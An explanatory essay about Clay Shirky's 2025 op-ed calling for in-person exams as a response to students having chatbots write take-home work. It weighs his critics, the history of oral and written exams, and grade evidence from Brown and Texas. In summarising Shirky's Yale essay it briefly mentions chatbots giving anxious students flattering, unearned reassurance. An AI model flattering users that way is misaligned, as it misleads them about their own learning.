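# Clay Shirky's 2025 New York Times op-ed on in-person assessment and AI cheating

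## What Shirky argued and how he came to it

Clay Shirky is an American writer on the internet and a vice provost at New York University (NYU), where he helps teachers and students adapt to new digital tools. Generative AI software such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, can write a passable college essay faster than a person can type one. Shirky had concluded that universities could not talk students out of using it to write their essays, so in an opinion piece published by the New York Times on 26 August 2025, he urged universities to move away from take-home essays and toward work that students do in front of a teacher, on paper or aloud.

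Some readers were as surprised by the author as by the advice. Shirky became famous for *Here Comes Everybody*, a book about crowds of ordinary people producing things together online, and the writing teacher Krause, in *Enough With the Blue-books Already!* (2025), could hardly believe that the same man now wanted handwritten exams. Between the book and the op-ed, according to NYU's student newspaper, Washington Square News, Shirky taught interactive media at NYU Shanghai and was its chief information officer. He was vice provost for education technologies when ChatGPT came out, so he had to guide the university's response, and he has since talked with hundreds of teachers and students about it. He described an approach that changed from semester to semester, according to the notes to Reqless' *AI for Higher Education* (2025), a podcast he joined that February. The op-ed largely explains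 why his own office's advice had not worked.

Shirky wants to replace take-home work, the essays, problem sets and exams that students do unsupervised outside class, with supervised assessment. This means any graded work, written or spoken, that a student does in the presence of a teacher or proctor. For written exams, American colleges have long used the blue book, a cheap stapled booklet in which students handwrite their answers. Salon (2025) describes it as having 24 pages and a blue cover, and reports that the biggest American manufacturer was in very high demand as the 2025 school year began. Teachers who keep take-home work can use an AI detector, software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. When it flags a human's writing as AI (a false positive), a student may be accused of cheating on work they did themselves.

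### The diagnosis of April 2025

Shirky had published most of his reasoning four months before the op-ed, in the Chronicle of Higher Education, a newspaper for American academics. Shirky (2025), in *Is AI Enhancing Education or Replacing It?*, argues that the real product of a college course is the student's experience of doing the work. He takes this principle from the theorist Herbert Simon, who held that learning comes only from what the student does and thinks. Shirky says nobody needs another 1,500 words on Hamlet from an undergraduate, and he rounds the economic value of assignments such as papers and exams to zero. He calls an assignment a MacGuffin, the film-maker's word for an object that matters only because it sets the characters moving.

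Grading papers relied on two assumptions: that students have to understand a subject and organize their thoughts to write about it, and that grading their writing therefore also measures the effort and thought behind it. Shirky admits that this logic was never fully reliable. But with a chatbot, a student can produce a paper without doing that work, and the grade may then have nothing to do with what the student has learned.

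Shirky still saw a place for AI in teaching. Chatbots are good at explaining difficult concepts and writing practice quizzes, and a student can ask one whether the meaning of a draft is clear. He calls this engaged use, as opposed to lazy use, which is using AI to avoid the work. His office had advised teachers to stress the link between effort and learning, and to answer AI-written work with a second chance instead of just a lower grade. In late 2024, distressed teachers who had followed this advice began telling him that it was not working as well as everyone had hoped. One NYU professor had reworded his standard assignments so that the chatbots available then would fail at them. His students complained that the work was now too hard and that he was interfering with their "learning styles". One asked for an extension because ChatGPT had been down the day the assignment was due.

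From such conversations Shirky came to think that lazy and engaged use of AI are independent options, a claim on which much of his later writing depends. He and his colleagues had pictured them as two ends of a spectrum, so that encouraging engaged use would also reduce lazy use. But a student can ask a chatbot to criticize one essay, have it write the next, and mix the two approaches on a third. If that is right, a teacher who introduces AI for test preparation may do some good without reducing the amount of ghostwritten homework. Universities then need a separate way to discourage lazy use, which Shirky thinks is much harder than encouraging engaged use.

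Persuading students is hard because they already agree that giving an assignment to ChatGPT does as much for their minds as moving a barbell with a forklift does for their muscles. They do it anyway, much as people skip the gym. Shirky attributes much of this to anxiety about grades, jobs and time. He quotes a Reddit post, apparently by an NYU senior, who hated relying on ChatGPT for homework but had fallen too far behind to stop. Students also tend to misread a little struggle as a sign that they are not learning, and a smooth explanation as a sign that they are.

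The published research he cites is mostly about harm. "Generative AI Can Harm Learning", a 2024 study, found that students did better while they had access to GPT-4, but after losing it did worse than students who had never had it. In an older experiment with a calculator programmed to give wrong answers, four in ten students accepted that a woman born in 1945 was 114 in 1994. He offers no comparable study for the independence claim, which rests on what teachers and students told him. He also hedges it, calling the spectrum picture "not true, or at least not true enough." A proper test would compare how much lazy use occurs in classes that teach engaged use and in classes that don't.

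He ends with a court case from Tennessee. A boy known in court papers as William A., who had dyslexia, dictated his topics into a computer, pasted the words into a chatbot, and ran the resulting paper through Grammarly. He finished high school in 2024 with a 3.4 grade average but could not read. In February 2025 an appellate judge upheld a ruling that his schools had failed him. Shirky compares William to the man in the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980 in which somebody who knows no Chinese produces perfect Chinese replies by following instructions. The case vividly shows how little a text can reflect its supposed author's understanding. It is weaker evidence about ordinary undergraduates, because William's schools had expressly allowed the technology as part of a plan for his disability. At this point Shirky had no remedy. He wrote that the obvious response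 was to persuade students to use AI well, but that universities did not know how to do that.

### The op-ed's premises

Shirky proposed his remedy in August 2025 in *Students Hate Them. Universities Need Them*. The op-ed opens at a meeting on NYU's Abu Dhabi campus the previous autumn. A philosophy professor, arms crossed, told Shirky that he had talked with his students about how AI could interfere with their learning, as Shirky's office had suggested, and that it hadn't worked.

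1. Persuasion failed. Shirky had counselled engaged use, and students went on using AI to write their papers and skip the reading, according to Ma (2025), in *Colleges should go ‘medieval’ on students to beat AI cheating*, a news report on the op-ed.
2. Redesigned assignments failed. The summary in Academica's *To combat AI, higher ed can draw on an older, more relational* mentions two kinds, "AI-proof" assignments and exercises in which students critique a chatbot's output. The trouble with critiques, as Gans, in *Blue books are a bad idea*, explains, is that students can use AI for those too. Krause quotes Shirky's own verdict on redesign, which is a parenthesis: "(We've tried.)"
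3. AI detectors produce too many false positives to be reliable, so teachers cannot use them to police take-home work (Ma again is the source for this step).
4. Learning needs effort. In a passage that Gans reproduces, Shirky defines learning as "a change in long-term memory" and observes that most of the mental effort in writing is now optional.
5. Universities must therefore require the effort, by having students show what they know "in real time".

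The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone. It also requires the list of failed alternatives to be complete, and the failures are ones that Shirky's own office and colleagues experienced. Supervision must also produce the right effort. An exam lasts one to three hours, but most of the learning has to happen in the weeks before it, when the student is alone with the chatbot. A blue book exam compels that earlier work only if students expect the exam and believe they cannot pass without studying. In required office hours, some of the thinking takes place in front of the teacher, so Shirky's argument seems to support the conversational formats more directly than the handwritten ones.

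According to Ma, Shirky's list includes in-class blue book essays, required office hours and oral exams, in which the examiner can ask follow-up questions. Krause's account adds Socratic dialogue and question-and-answer with the class. Teachers may also have to keep laptops and phones out of class, because some students have used chatbots to answer when called on. Shirky denies that any of this lowers standards. Academica quotes him describing it as a return to "an older, more relational model of higher education". Gans quotes him as writing that colleges are in "the identity formation business", not the business of transferring information, which helps to explain why he lists office hours alongside exams.

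Shirky concedes that his proposal has limits. Krause quotes him as saying that in-class conversation is "a nonstarter" for lecture classes with hundreds of students. (The hosts of WHYY's *How to combat AI in college classrooms*, a radio programme with Shirky as guest, raised the same doubt about large universities.) He also concedes that many students and teachers are sceptical of the change, and that timed work may favour people who think quickly over people who think deeply. A grade that rewards speed can rank students in the wrong order even if they all did the work. Shirky appears to accept that trade. He called the medieval options "an attempt to insist on students doing work, not just pantomiming it", which puts securing effort ahead of measuring ability. Krause rejects the trade as bad teaching, and Gans rejects it as too expensive.

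Earlier in August, Katie Day Good, a media historian at Calvin University in Grand Rapids, had also made a case for blue books in "Bring Back the Blue-Book Exam," published in the Chronicle. AI had made her rethink take-home essays too, but by Krause's account she values the handwriting itself, which she finds full of personality and thinks restores trust between student and teacher. She expected her students to object, but in a passage that the James G. Martin Center's *Reclaiming Pen and Paper* quotes, she says none did. At finals they wrote by hand for three hours. Her experience alone cannot settle whether the headline on Shirky's piece is right that students hate these exams. If students typed their essays in a supervised room on computers with no internet connection, that would fully satisfy Shirky's argument, but Good would lose the handwriting she cares about most.

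### How medieval the medieval turn is

Shirky calls the shift a "medieval turn" and argues that losing the take-home essay should shock nobody, because it is not an ancient tradition. He supports this with a short history, which the blog post *RETVRN* (2025) reproduces. In 1355 the arts faculty at Paris forbade masters to lecture slowly enough for students to copy them word for word. Oxford and Cambridge did not seriously adopt written exams until the 18th and 19th centuries. Early American colleges also examined students orally, and student compositions spread only when American universities began copying German universities in the 1870s.

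The Paris rule is about lecturing, not exams, and a ban on dictation suggests that some masters were dictating. But Shirky is right about how students were examined. Redeem TV's *A guild of learners* explains that a medieval student became a master of arts by satisfying his examiners in a disputation, a formal oral debate. The standard account of what came later is a 2001 article by the historian Christopher Stray, which Musgrave summarizes at length in *When tests changed*. Until about 1800, exams at Oxford and Cambridge were public, oral and in Latin, and any graduate who had stayed on could challenge the candidate.

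Sources give different dates for the first written exam at Cambridge, mostly because they date different things. In *The History of Written Assessments*, written for a company that sells tests, Andrews follows Stray in finding a written assessment in Trinity College's 1560 statutes. Wonkhe, a British higher education site, begins with Trinity in 1702. Both were tests within one college. For the university's own degree exam, Cambridge University Library's *Senate House examination* dates the oral test to about 1725, written answers to mostly dictated questions to 1772, and printed question papers to 1827. Musgrave says the top-ranked students were already working from printed papers in the 1790s, and Starkey (2016), in *Thoughts on exams*, dates the first written paper to 1800. All these dates except 1560 fall in the two centuries Shirky named.

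The reasons universities moved from oral to written exams support his argument less well. Cambridge wanted finer rankings than a debate could give, it was teaching more mathematics, which is easier to examine on paper, and people had lost patience with favouritism. Oxford kept oral exams for longer, but enrolment rose while the number of examiners did not, and Musgrave reports that by the end they had a backlog of half a year. Shirky does mention technical subjects and student numbers as causes, and he concedes that numbers are a difficulty today too. Speaking aloud did not guarantee original thought either, because undergraduates handed down manuscripts of standard arguments from one generation to the next. Oral exams still had defenders in the 1850s, one of whom said that they catch out "the crammer", which is close to what their advocates now say about ChatGPT.

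Written exams arrived in the United States a little before written compositions. Harvard Gazette's *This month in Harvard history* (2006) records that on 9 March 1857 the faculty voted to hold annual exams in writing instead of by recitation, in which students repeated their lessons aloud. The Harvard Crimson stated in 1882 that written exams were unknown at the college before 1857. The blog post *Pens down* (2010) quotes an article that says Yale and Harvard started written tests in the 1830s. The two Harvard publications are probably more reliable about Harvard, and either date is compatible with Shirky's 1870s, which refers to compositions.

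Nobody seems sure where the blue book came from. The Harvard Gazette associates it with the 1857 reform. Pipe Dream, the student newspaper at Binghamton University, repeats a story that it originated at Butler University in the late 1920s, but also mentions references to blue books at Yale in the 1860s, which would rule Butler out. In The Daily Tar Heel's *We were used to snagging them on the way to class* (2017), an archivist at the University of North Carolina says only that blue books have been around for over a century. On any of these accounts, the blue book is a product of the move to writing that displaced oral exams. "Medieval" therefore fits oral exams and questioning students in class, but not a timed essay in a booklet. Shirky may well have seen this, since he calls the blue book one sign of change and then turns to "older practices". His history shows that universities have changed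 how they examine before, but not whether students would learn more if universities changed back.

### After the op-ed

In an October 2025 interview with Washington Square News, Shirky shifted the emphasis away from the "cheating crisis" of his headline. "The single biggest issue here is not cheating, it's learning loss," he said, repeating his April argument that students fail to learn when AI does the work that would have taught them. He added that the people who assign the work also grade it, which makes them "both coaches and referees", and that the more students see them as referees, the harder it becomes to talk honestly about AI. Students had told NYU that they were reluctant to disclose their AI use even when the university promised that they would not get into trouble. Shirky did not say how this fits with the op-ed. It fits a little awkwardly, because a proctored exam makes the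 teacher more of a referee, though questioning a student in conversation leaves more room for coaching.

In his own classes, Shirky set the deadline for the final paper in week 12 and then had every student answer questions about what they had written. This was milder than what the op-ed proposes, since the students still wrote the paper. He now recommends in-person discussion as a response to AI, but he preferred talking without screens long before ChatGPT and had banned laptops and phones from his classes in 2014. Meanwhile, NYU was giving all its students access to Google's Gemini and NotebookLM, partly so that richer students would not have better AI than poorer ones. That policy fits well enough with the view that the two kinds of AI use are independent, but it would be hard to defend if more AI use always meant more lazy use.

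In *I, chatbot*, a Yale Alumni Magazine essay that had reader comments by early January 2026, Shirky keeps the core of his April argument. A tire factory exists to make tires, he writes, but the important output of a history class is historians, and the papers are there to create effort. He still thinks a student's output is no longer a good proxy for their insight. He does not repeat his call for supervised exams. He describes guidelines, training for teachers, and a Yale scheme in which students help faculty revise exams and assignments, and he calls the usual guidelines and training only a partial response. He also says the motive to worry about is anxiety more than laziness. The April essay also raised anxiety, but this one adds flattery, the unearned reassurance that chatbots give nervous students.

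He has been less consistent about how sudden the change from AI is. In October he told the student newspaper that he disliked the story of ever-faster change and that people should stop treating AI as an "unprecedented meteor strike". In the Yale essay he said he had never seen anything adopted so quickly. By February he was calling AI "a meteor strike" on universities' systems for academic integrity. The Yale essay partly reconciles these statements, since he says there that students took up the tools very fast while universities have been slow to work them into teaching.

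The missing call for exams was probably not a retreat. In his next New York Times op-ed, *Students Are Skipping the Hardest Part of Growing Up*, Shirky (2026) notes that higher education is "already shifting to oral exams" and suggests that other parts of life, including job interviews and office work, could become more oral too. The op-ed is about what he calls emotional offloading, the use of AI to avoid the strain of dealing with other people. Some students, for instance, use AI to avoid an unscripted conversation with a professor even when no grade is at stake. This worries him more than ghostwritten history papers do. He still reasons much as he did in August, arguing that individual willpower will not be enough. He points to smartphones, whose overuse schools and governments left to personal restraint for almost two decades before trying classroom bans and real age limits.

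In a March 2026 interview with New Zealand's public radio, RNZ's *Using AI to avoid hard conversations* (2026), Shirky still described encouraging creative use of AI and discouraging shortcuts as two separate problems. The same month, Gecker (2026), in *You won't be able to AI your way through an oral exam*, reported that more NYU teachers were requiring office hours, assigning presentations and calling on students without warning. Shirky told her that these teachers wanted to look their students in the eye and ask whether they knew the material.

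## The case against returning to supervised exams

None of the three main replies to the op-ed denies that students use AI to avoid work. Steven Krause, who teaches writing, thinks supervised exams are bad teaching and that good teaching can cope with AI. Joshua Gans, an economist at a business school, thinks supervised exams make assessment more expensive just when AI could make it nearly free. *Edu Ex Machina*, a student's essay in the magazine *The Point*, describes courses that had already given up take-home papers and what she thinks she lost as a result.

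### Krause on teaching

Krause begins with online students, whom no proctor can watch. By his rough figures, a little over half of college students take at least one online class, and about a quarter take only online classes. Many of these classes are asynchronous, so students choose when to work and there is no set time for an exam. Krause asks whether the teacher should collect blue books by snail mail, and he notes that Shirky never raises the problem in the op-ed. A defender of Shirky could partly answer this by pointing to oral exams, which can be held in classes that meet by video. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that some American colleges turned to them during the COVID-19 pandemic because they worried about online cheating. But oral exams do little for students who chose an asynchronous course because they can't be anywhere at a set time.

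Krause's second objection is that nobody writes especially well when timed and watched, with no chance to revise or get comments from classmates. He thinks the result is closer to filling out a form than to writing, and he would rather give a short-answer or multiple-choice test. This objection is hard to answer for a writing course, but Shirky mainly wants students to do the reading and thinking, and a rough essay may be enough for that. In *Beating AI in the Classroom*, which does not mention Shirky, the Princeton historian Bell describes replacing the short paper in a seminar on the Enlightenment with three in-class exercises in blue books. His students disliked the distrust this implied, but he thought the course improved because they had to review what they had read, which made later discussions better. This is one teacher's impression of one seminar, but it suggests that timed writing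 can help students learn history even if it does little for their prose.

Blue books can also be used for practice. Kane and Mason, in *Blue Books Reimagined*, want to turn what they call a surveillance tool into a space for reflection. Mason used the booklets for in-class journaling and practice writing, according to a passage reproduced in Guhlin's *MyNotes* (2025). Such use would answer much of Krause's complaint about timed writing if students could return to the practice pieces and revise them.

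Krause's harshest charge is that using blue books is lazy. He thinks teachers should rewrite assignments so that AI is no help, or so that students use it in a specific, useful way. In the early 1990s he saw English teachers try to restrict spelling checkers and online sources, and he thinks teachers are showing the same reluctance to change now. Shirky answers that NYU tried redesigning assignments and it failed. It also failed for Bell, who made his essay prompts as tricky and as specific to the reading as he could and still got an acceptable B+ paper from ChatGPT each time.

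The historian Jonathan Rees reports success with redesigned assignments in *The AI Nuisance*, an article for the American Association of University Professors. He requires students to use important terms from his lectures, to underline their thesis and, in his survey course, to take their primary sources from a specific database or website. He says students who paste all the terms into a prompt get back an essay full of unrelated terms, which earns a bad grade. But Rees also says he cannot be certain when a paper is AI-written and grades what is in front of him. He therefore sees bad AI papers fail but doesn't know how many good ones have passed. Bell's test is better because he gave the prompts to the chatbot himself. Rees's belief that AI cannot carry an argument through an essay also looks out of date. In *AI Is Killing Higher Ed. Here’s How to Save It*, the philosopher Kumar (2026) says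 the best current models easily pass even in advanced courses.

Krause also thinks teachers should enforce their rules. He asks why the philosophy professor in Shirky's opening story didn't fail his students if he could tell they were cheating. In Krause's own classes, pasting AI output into work that a student claims to have written counts as cheating. When a paper doesn't sound like the student, or the document's editing history looks wrong, he talks to the student and offers a second chance. Every student he has confronted has confessed, often in tears. Almost all of them go on to pass, and he has failed a couple who cheated again. By contrast, several of Kumar's students denied cheating. One sent him a chat log as proof of innocence, but the log began after Kumar had confronted the student.

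Krause admits that some students have probably fooled him. The confessions he gets come only from students he suspected strongly enough to confront, so they don't show how many he missed. He also offers second chances much like the ones Shirky's office had recommended, which disappointed NYU teachers. Krause may have an advantage over those teachers. His students write a great deal, including discussion posts and drafts of a research project, so he has a fair idea of how each of them sounds.

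That leads to Krause's last proposal, a limit of 25 students in every class. Replying to Shirky's concession about large lectures, he says that small classes may be the old practice most worth bringing back, though he grants that this is not logistically possible and would not end AI cheating. A class of 25 would also make Shirky's office hours and oral exams much easier to run, so on this point the two want nearly the same thing. But small classes are not enough by themselves. The student in The Point describes a class of seven in which a freshman read an AI-generated contribution aloud word for word.

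### Gans on what assessment is for

Gans gives two reasons why universities assess students. One is to certify that they have learned something, for employers and for the students themselves. He thinks teachers are the wrong people to do this, since they are judging the results of their own work, and he takes the growing number of tests that employers set as a sign that employers don't trust grades. The other reason is to make students study more than they would choose to. *Has AI Eaten my Career Part 3* (McLaughlin and Schaffer, 2026) makes a similar distinction in economic terms. Education can build human capital, the knowledge and skill that make people productive, and it can signal to employers which graduates to hire.

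Shirky's proposal is mostly about making students study, and Gans is not sure universities should. His own students are adults who pay their own way, and he wonders why he should push them to study more than they want to if AI lets them avoid it. One answer is that students are influenced by what they think their peers do. McLaughlin and Schaffer cite research in which students believed their peers used and abused AI more than they themselves did, and call the result an arms race. A student who has a chatbot write her paper because she thinks everyone else does may be studying less than she wants to. She might welcome a rule that bound the whole class, as might the NYU students who told their teachers they disliked depending on ChatGPT.

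Shirky is closer to Gans on certification than the op-ed suggests. He later complained that teachers have to be both coaches and referees, and Gans would give the refereeing to an independent body. That could make teachers and students more honest with each other about AI, but candidates could use the same chatbots to cheat on the independent body's exams, so it would presumably have to supervise them too.

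Gans's main objection is that supervision makes each assessment more expensive, and therefore a poor way to keep students studying all term. He remembers pushing everything into memory for a couple of weeks for exams 40 years ago, then promptly forgetting it. Shirky defines learning as a change in long-term memory, and cramming fails by that definition. This is probably the best point in Gans's essay. But students cram because exams are rare and important, and a supervised exam need not be either. Bell's three exercises took place during the semester, though they used up class time, and oral exams for large classes take far more time.

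Gans also uses an old saying of Shirky's against him: "Institutions will try to preserve the problem to which they are the solution." Shirky said this in a talk in March 2010, according to Popik's *Institutions will try to preserve the problem*. The following month, the technology writer Kevin Kelly named it the Shirky principle on his blog. Kelly's example, in The Technium's *The Shirky Principle*, is trade unions, which began as a solution to managers who exploited workers. He argues that companies now feel they need managers to offset the unions, so each side keeps the other going without anyone having to intend it. Gans says universities are doing the same thing with exams. They know how to run an assessment without AI, so they offer that, and the underlying problem of assessment remains unsolved. Gans, an economist, restates the principle to say that organizations promote the value of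 whatever scarce thing they own.

This is a funny argument against exams, but a weak one. Exams might work even if universities had selfish reasons for liking them, and it is hard to see what those reasons would be. Supervision costs universities money, and Shirky came to support it only after his office had spent years recommending something else. The principle is a stronger argument against Shirky's undefended assumption that teachers should keep grading their own students.

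Gans wants assessment to take so little work that nobody has to ration it. AI would set tests and hold oral exams continually, and students could repeat them until they had mastered the material. He once let students revise and resubmit assignments for a better grade. This was more work, but he stopped because students who had done well the first time objected to others getting a second chance. He regrets giving in. Easier marking would not have solved that problem. Those students apparently wanted the grade to set them apart, which is a reason to separate certification from learning before trying his plan.

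A more obvious problem with the plan is that a student who takes the test alone can have a chatbot take it for her, and unlimited retakes give the chatbot unlimited chances to pass. Gans hopes to make cheating more trouble than learning the material, but concedes that this "may be fantasy". If the tests don't count towards a grade, students have little reason to cheat, but they also lose much of the push to study that he thinks assessment provides. If the tests do count, someone has to supervise them. AI could still do the marking, and one proctor can watch many students, so this might well be cheaper than the exams Gans remembers. A course could offer unlimited practice tests at home and a short supervised test every few weeks, which would keep a good part of his plan but also accept a good part of Shirky's. Bell, however, imagines an ambitious sub-dean proposing oral exams run by AI, and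 says he would quit at that point.

### The loss of the long paper

The student in The Point took a spring course on the history of AI that had quizzes instead of essays and graded partly on attendance. A history lecture course known for teaching writing had replaced its final paper with a proctored exam, and her religion course had shortened its assignments. She thinks her professors' concerns about AI were justified. She says most students use AI less to produce sentences than to do the thinking that comes before writing. For example, they have it analyse the assigned chapter or supply rebuttals for a discussion.

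She complains that nobody asked her to work on one thought for longer than a couple of hours. Her in-class essays and self-timed finals grew more superficial as she learned that she could get away with gaps in her reasoning. Eventually her work began to remind her of AI, because she was mostly restating the assigned texts plausibly. She adds that the professors she most admires, the ones who care about how students think, are the most likely to give up what made their courses good.

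This is one student's view of her own mind, and Shirky did not propose some of what she describes, such as grading attendance. But her account shows a drawback that is easy to miss in his argument. Dropping the paper may force some students who would have used a chatbot to do their own work, but it also takes the paper away from those who would have written it themselves. Underwood (2023) discusses an early version of this concern from the political theorist Corey Robin, who worried that without take-home essays, teachers could lose a chance to teach self-critique, because writing lets people look at their own thoughts coldly and from a distance.

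How much the loss matters depends on what long writing is for. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suggests separating essential skills from incidental ones in *How AI Is Changing Higher Education*, a forum in the Chronicle (Mounk, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Schools still teach children arithmetic, but calculus students use calculators, because for them arithmetic is incidental. A long paper may be incidental in an introductory survey course, where the teacher mostly wants to know whether students did the reading. It is harder to say the same for the future historians Shirky wants a history class to produce, since historians write long arguments.

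An ungraded long paper would remove one reason to cheat, and some students would probably write it. Hodges, in *Returning to Thought in the Age of Machine Learning*, found that students in a history course at Chapman University generally wanted to keep writing take-home essays. However, they were talking to their teacher, and even students who want to write essays might not write an ungraded one in a busy week. If Shirky is right that students already know shortcuts harm them and take them anyway, ungraded papers would mostly help those who need the least pushing. Bell's compromise is to keep term papers but make them count for less. He still expects writing skills to get worse, but hopes students will at least become better speakers.

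Partial supervision looks more promising, and Shirky's habit of questioning his own students about their final papers suggests that he would accept it. A professor who commented on Shirky's Yale essay treats writing and defending a paper as a single assignment, though he warns that this soon becomes unworkable as student numbers grow. Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026) reports that deans are trying such methods because they fear students' "cognitive surrender" to AI. But a defence at the end may not prevent the loss that the student in The Point describes. A student could have a chatbot work out the argument, study the result, and defend it well without any practice in building an argument herself. To protect that practice, the teacher would also have to be there near the beginning, when the student chooses a question and makes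 an outline. The drafting in between could stay unsupervised.

### Critics who were not replying to Shirky

A week before the op-ed, the journalism professor Sturgill (2025) raised some of the same objections in *Blue Books and In-Class Writing Are Not a Panacea*, a post on the Center for Engaged Learning's blog. She pointed out that in-class writing uses time that teachers need for other things. Before laptops, her own first-year writing course used class time to analyze pieces of writing, and students did their own writing elsewhere. Teachers could have students learn the material at home instead, but only if students are motivated enough to do it, which is in doubt. She also worries that many students now write slowly or illegibly by hand, and that those from private schools may have had more practice. Computers without an internet connection would solve the handwriting problem but would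 not free up class time. Required office hours, which Shirky also recommends, take up the teacher's time instead of class time.

Her last worry is about careers, because many employers are interested in AI or already expect graduates to use it well. This is an argument against a degree with no AI in it, but Shirky still favours engaged use of AI.

In *Return of handwritten essays is a hopeless response to ChatGPT*, published four days before the op-ed, Sarofian-Butin (2025) compares blue books to the old joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because it is easier to see there. He thinks teachers should guide and grade the process of thinking instead of the finished product. But he calls software that tracks students' writing futile, and AI can produce notes and drafts as easily as final papers. His approach therefore seems to need a teacher present for some of the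 thinking, which makes it similar to a partly supervised paper. One reader replied that universities should make assessment secure before attempting the harder reforms.

Amanda Capelli teaches in the Expository Writing Program at NYU, the university Shirky advises, though her Newsday essay does not name him. She thinks it is a mistake to build teaching on the fear of cheating, and she blames grading. In her view, students learn by trying bad ideas and exposing them to criticism, but a system that grades every attempt punishes them for this, and AI lets them avoid the embarrassment. The remedy, she writes, is "bigger than asking students to use a pen instead of a keyboard" and requires universities to rethink grades altogether.

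Shirky would agree with some of this, since he too blames much AI use on anxiety about grades. An exam that decides most of a grade seems likely to make that anxiety worse. Capelli says less about what should replace present grading, and she admits that rewarding process over product might add to grade inflation. She also says that students turn to AI to save time, and gentler grading would not give them more time. One survey result she cites supports Shirky's case: students struggling with a concept preferred to ask a teacher or another student 84% of the time. In-class writing that teachers read but do not grade, like Mason's journals, would suit her argument better than a blue book exam.

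### The factual questions in dispute

Some of this is a disagreement about values, such as whether a university should make adults study. Much of the rest depends on facts:

- How much take-home work does AI now write, and do redesigned assignments reduce the amount? Krause and Rees need them to.
- How often can a teacher tell that a student has used AI, without accusing students who haven't?
- Do supervised exams make students study in the weeks beforehand, and do they still remember the material months later?
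- Which students do worse in timed or spoken exams than their knowledge deserves?
- What does it cost to examine hundreds of students in person, and can oral exams work for online classes?
- Do students who write no long papers become worse at reasoning, and would partly supervised papers prevent that?

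## Whether take-home work still shows what students know

Shirky's proposal would be demanding for teachers and students, so it needs good evidence for its premises that take-home work has lost much of its validity and that gentler remedies have failed. Validity is the degree to which a grade reflects the knowledge or skill it should measure. It can be lost without any cheating. If three students in a class of 30 cheat, most of the grades are still sound, but if the teacher lets all 30 use a chatbot, the grades may show little about what any of them can do alone, even though nobody has cheated.

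### A take-home exam at Brown

Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, had taught Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory for nearly two decades before he first gave the class a take-home midterm, in March 2026. A gunman had killed two students and injured nine at Brown the previous December, and quite a few students were anxious about sitting in a classroom. According to *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams* (2026), in the student newspaper The Brown Daily Herald, 40 of the 86 students scored 100 and the median was 98. Whitford (2026), in *Brown Professor Suspects Majority of His Class Used AI to Cheat*, reported an average of 96. The average had ranged from 65 to 80 in earlier years, and Serrano had made this exam harder because students had unlimited time.

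Serrano and his graders gave ChatGPT the exam questions. One question had a simple, direct proof, but ChatGPT gave a convoluted proof by contradiction, and many students had given the same one. Serrano also told The Brown Daily Herald that students who often studied together had handed in identical exams, with points lost on the same questions. That looks more like students copying from each other than using AI, so some of the cheating was probably a kind that unsupervised exams have always allowed.

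The professor told the class that the final would be in person, and that the take-home midterm would count only if the two sets of scores looked roughly alike. Eighteen students then dropped the course, and nine more stayed enrolled but missed the final. Gioino (2026) reports in *Humanity has chosen to become idiots* that 22 of those 27 had perfect midterms. The other 59 students averaged 48.6 on the final. Nineteen failed, including three who scored zero. Only two came within 10% of their midterm score, according to Tom's Hardware's *Professor suspected AI-powered cheating on take-home midterms, makes finals in-person*.

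The fall from 96 to 48.6 doesn't measure how much AI added to the midterm scores, because the two exams had different questions and students sat the second one in person, on a campus where some were still frightened of classrooms. The class also normally attracted up to 30 students, and Serrano thinks 86 came this time because he had promised take-home exams. Some of them may have been weaker or less interested than his usual students.

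Comparing each exam with earlier years is more informative. The midterm average was 16 points above the top of its usual range. Unlimited time might explain some of that, but the exam was also harder, and if the class was weaker than usual, its high scores are even more difficult to explain. The final average was about 16 points below the previous low of 65. A weaker class could explain much of that drop, as could students having let ChatGPT do their studying, and the scores don't distinguish between the two. The students who left make the drop look smaller, if anything, since most of them had perfect midterms and apparently did not want to take a supervised exam.

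Pascual (2026), in *Professor denounces mass AI fraud on an exam at Brown University*, reports that Serrano has conclusive evidence against at least 50 students. The score distributions make mass cheating very likely, but they don't identify 50 particular students. The exact number hardly matters for the exam's validity, because an exam on which nearly everyone gets an A cannot separate students who understand the subject from those who don't. Some students who scored 100 at home scored zero in person.

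Something similar happened a year earlier at the University of the Republic in Montevideo, Uruguay, where psychology teachers complained that students were getting perfect scores on virtual tests after just three minutes, according to MercoPress' *Uruguayan faculty warns students score top grades with AI's help* (2025). Extra time can't explain those scores, though a leaked answer key could. Both cases involve exams, while Shirky is mostly concerned with essays. A single class with a suspicious average also can't show how far the problem has spread.

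### Half a million grades in Texas

In *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (2026), Igor Chirikov, a higher education researcher at UC Berkeley, looked for the same effect across a whole university. He used about 507,000 grades from 319 courses at a large, selective public university in Texas, covering every fall semester from 2018 to 2025. Texas requires public universities to post their syllabi online, and he used a language model to list the tasks in each course's syllabus from August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. He measured each course's exposure to AI as the share of those tasks that involve writing or coding.

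Grades might have risen after 2022 for many reasons, so he compared how they changed in courses with a lot of writing and coding and in courses with little. The share of A grades had moved in parallel in both groups before ChatGPT, but afterwards it rose 13 percentage points more in the courses with a lot of writing and coding. As a check, he repeated the analysis with oral presentations, which AI is less able to do for a student, and found no effect.

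The 13 points are the estimated difference between a course made up entirely of writing and coding and a course with none. In the average course, writing and coding were 24% of the tasks, which implies a rise of about 3 points. The average share of A grades across all the courses went from 44% in 2022 to 48% in 2025. Chirikov also told reporters that "we have a C student who is now an A student", according to Axios' *The ChatGPT era prompts a boom in A-graded coursework* (2026). His paper doesn't support that as a typical case, since he found that AI mainly turned A-minus and B-plus grades into A's.

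His best evidence comes from comparing courses by how much homework counted toward the grade. If AI had helped students learn, or if better students had moved into writing courses, grades should have risen whether a course relied on homework or on exams. If AI was doing the work, grades should have risen mostly where homework counted for a lot. He split the courses at the median share of take-home work, which was 30% of the grade. Below the median, the exposure effect on A grades was 1.7 points, indistinguishable from zero. Above it, the effect was 16 points larger. That estimate is imprecise (its standard error implies a range of roughly 4 to 29 points), but it is hard to explain unless AI is improving unsupervised work in particular.

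This doesn't show that students cheated. Some teachers allowed AI, and a student who gets a chatbot's comments on a draft may honestly hand in a better essay. In both cases the grade reflects the student's unaided ability less closely than it used to. Grades also measure the change poorly, because 44% were already A's in 2022. If a student who used to earn A's now gets them by having a chatbot do the work, the data don't change. The study probably understates how much work AI is doing, but it doesn't show that take-home grades have become worthless.

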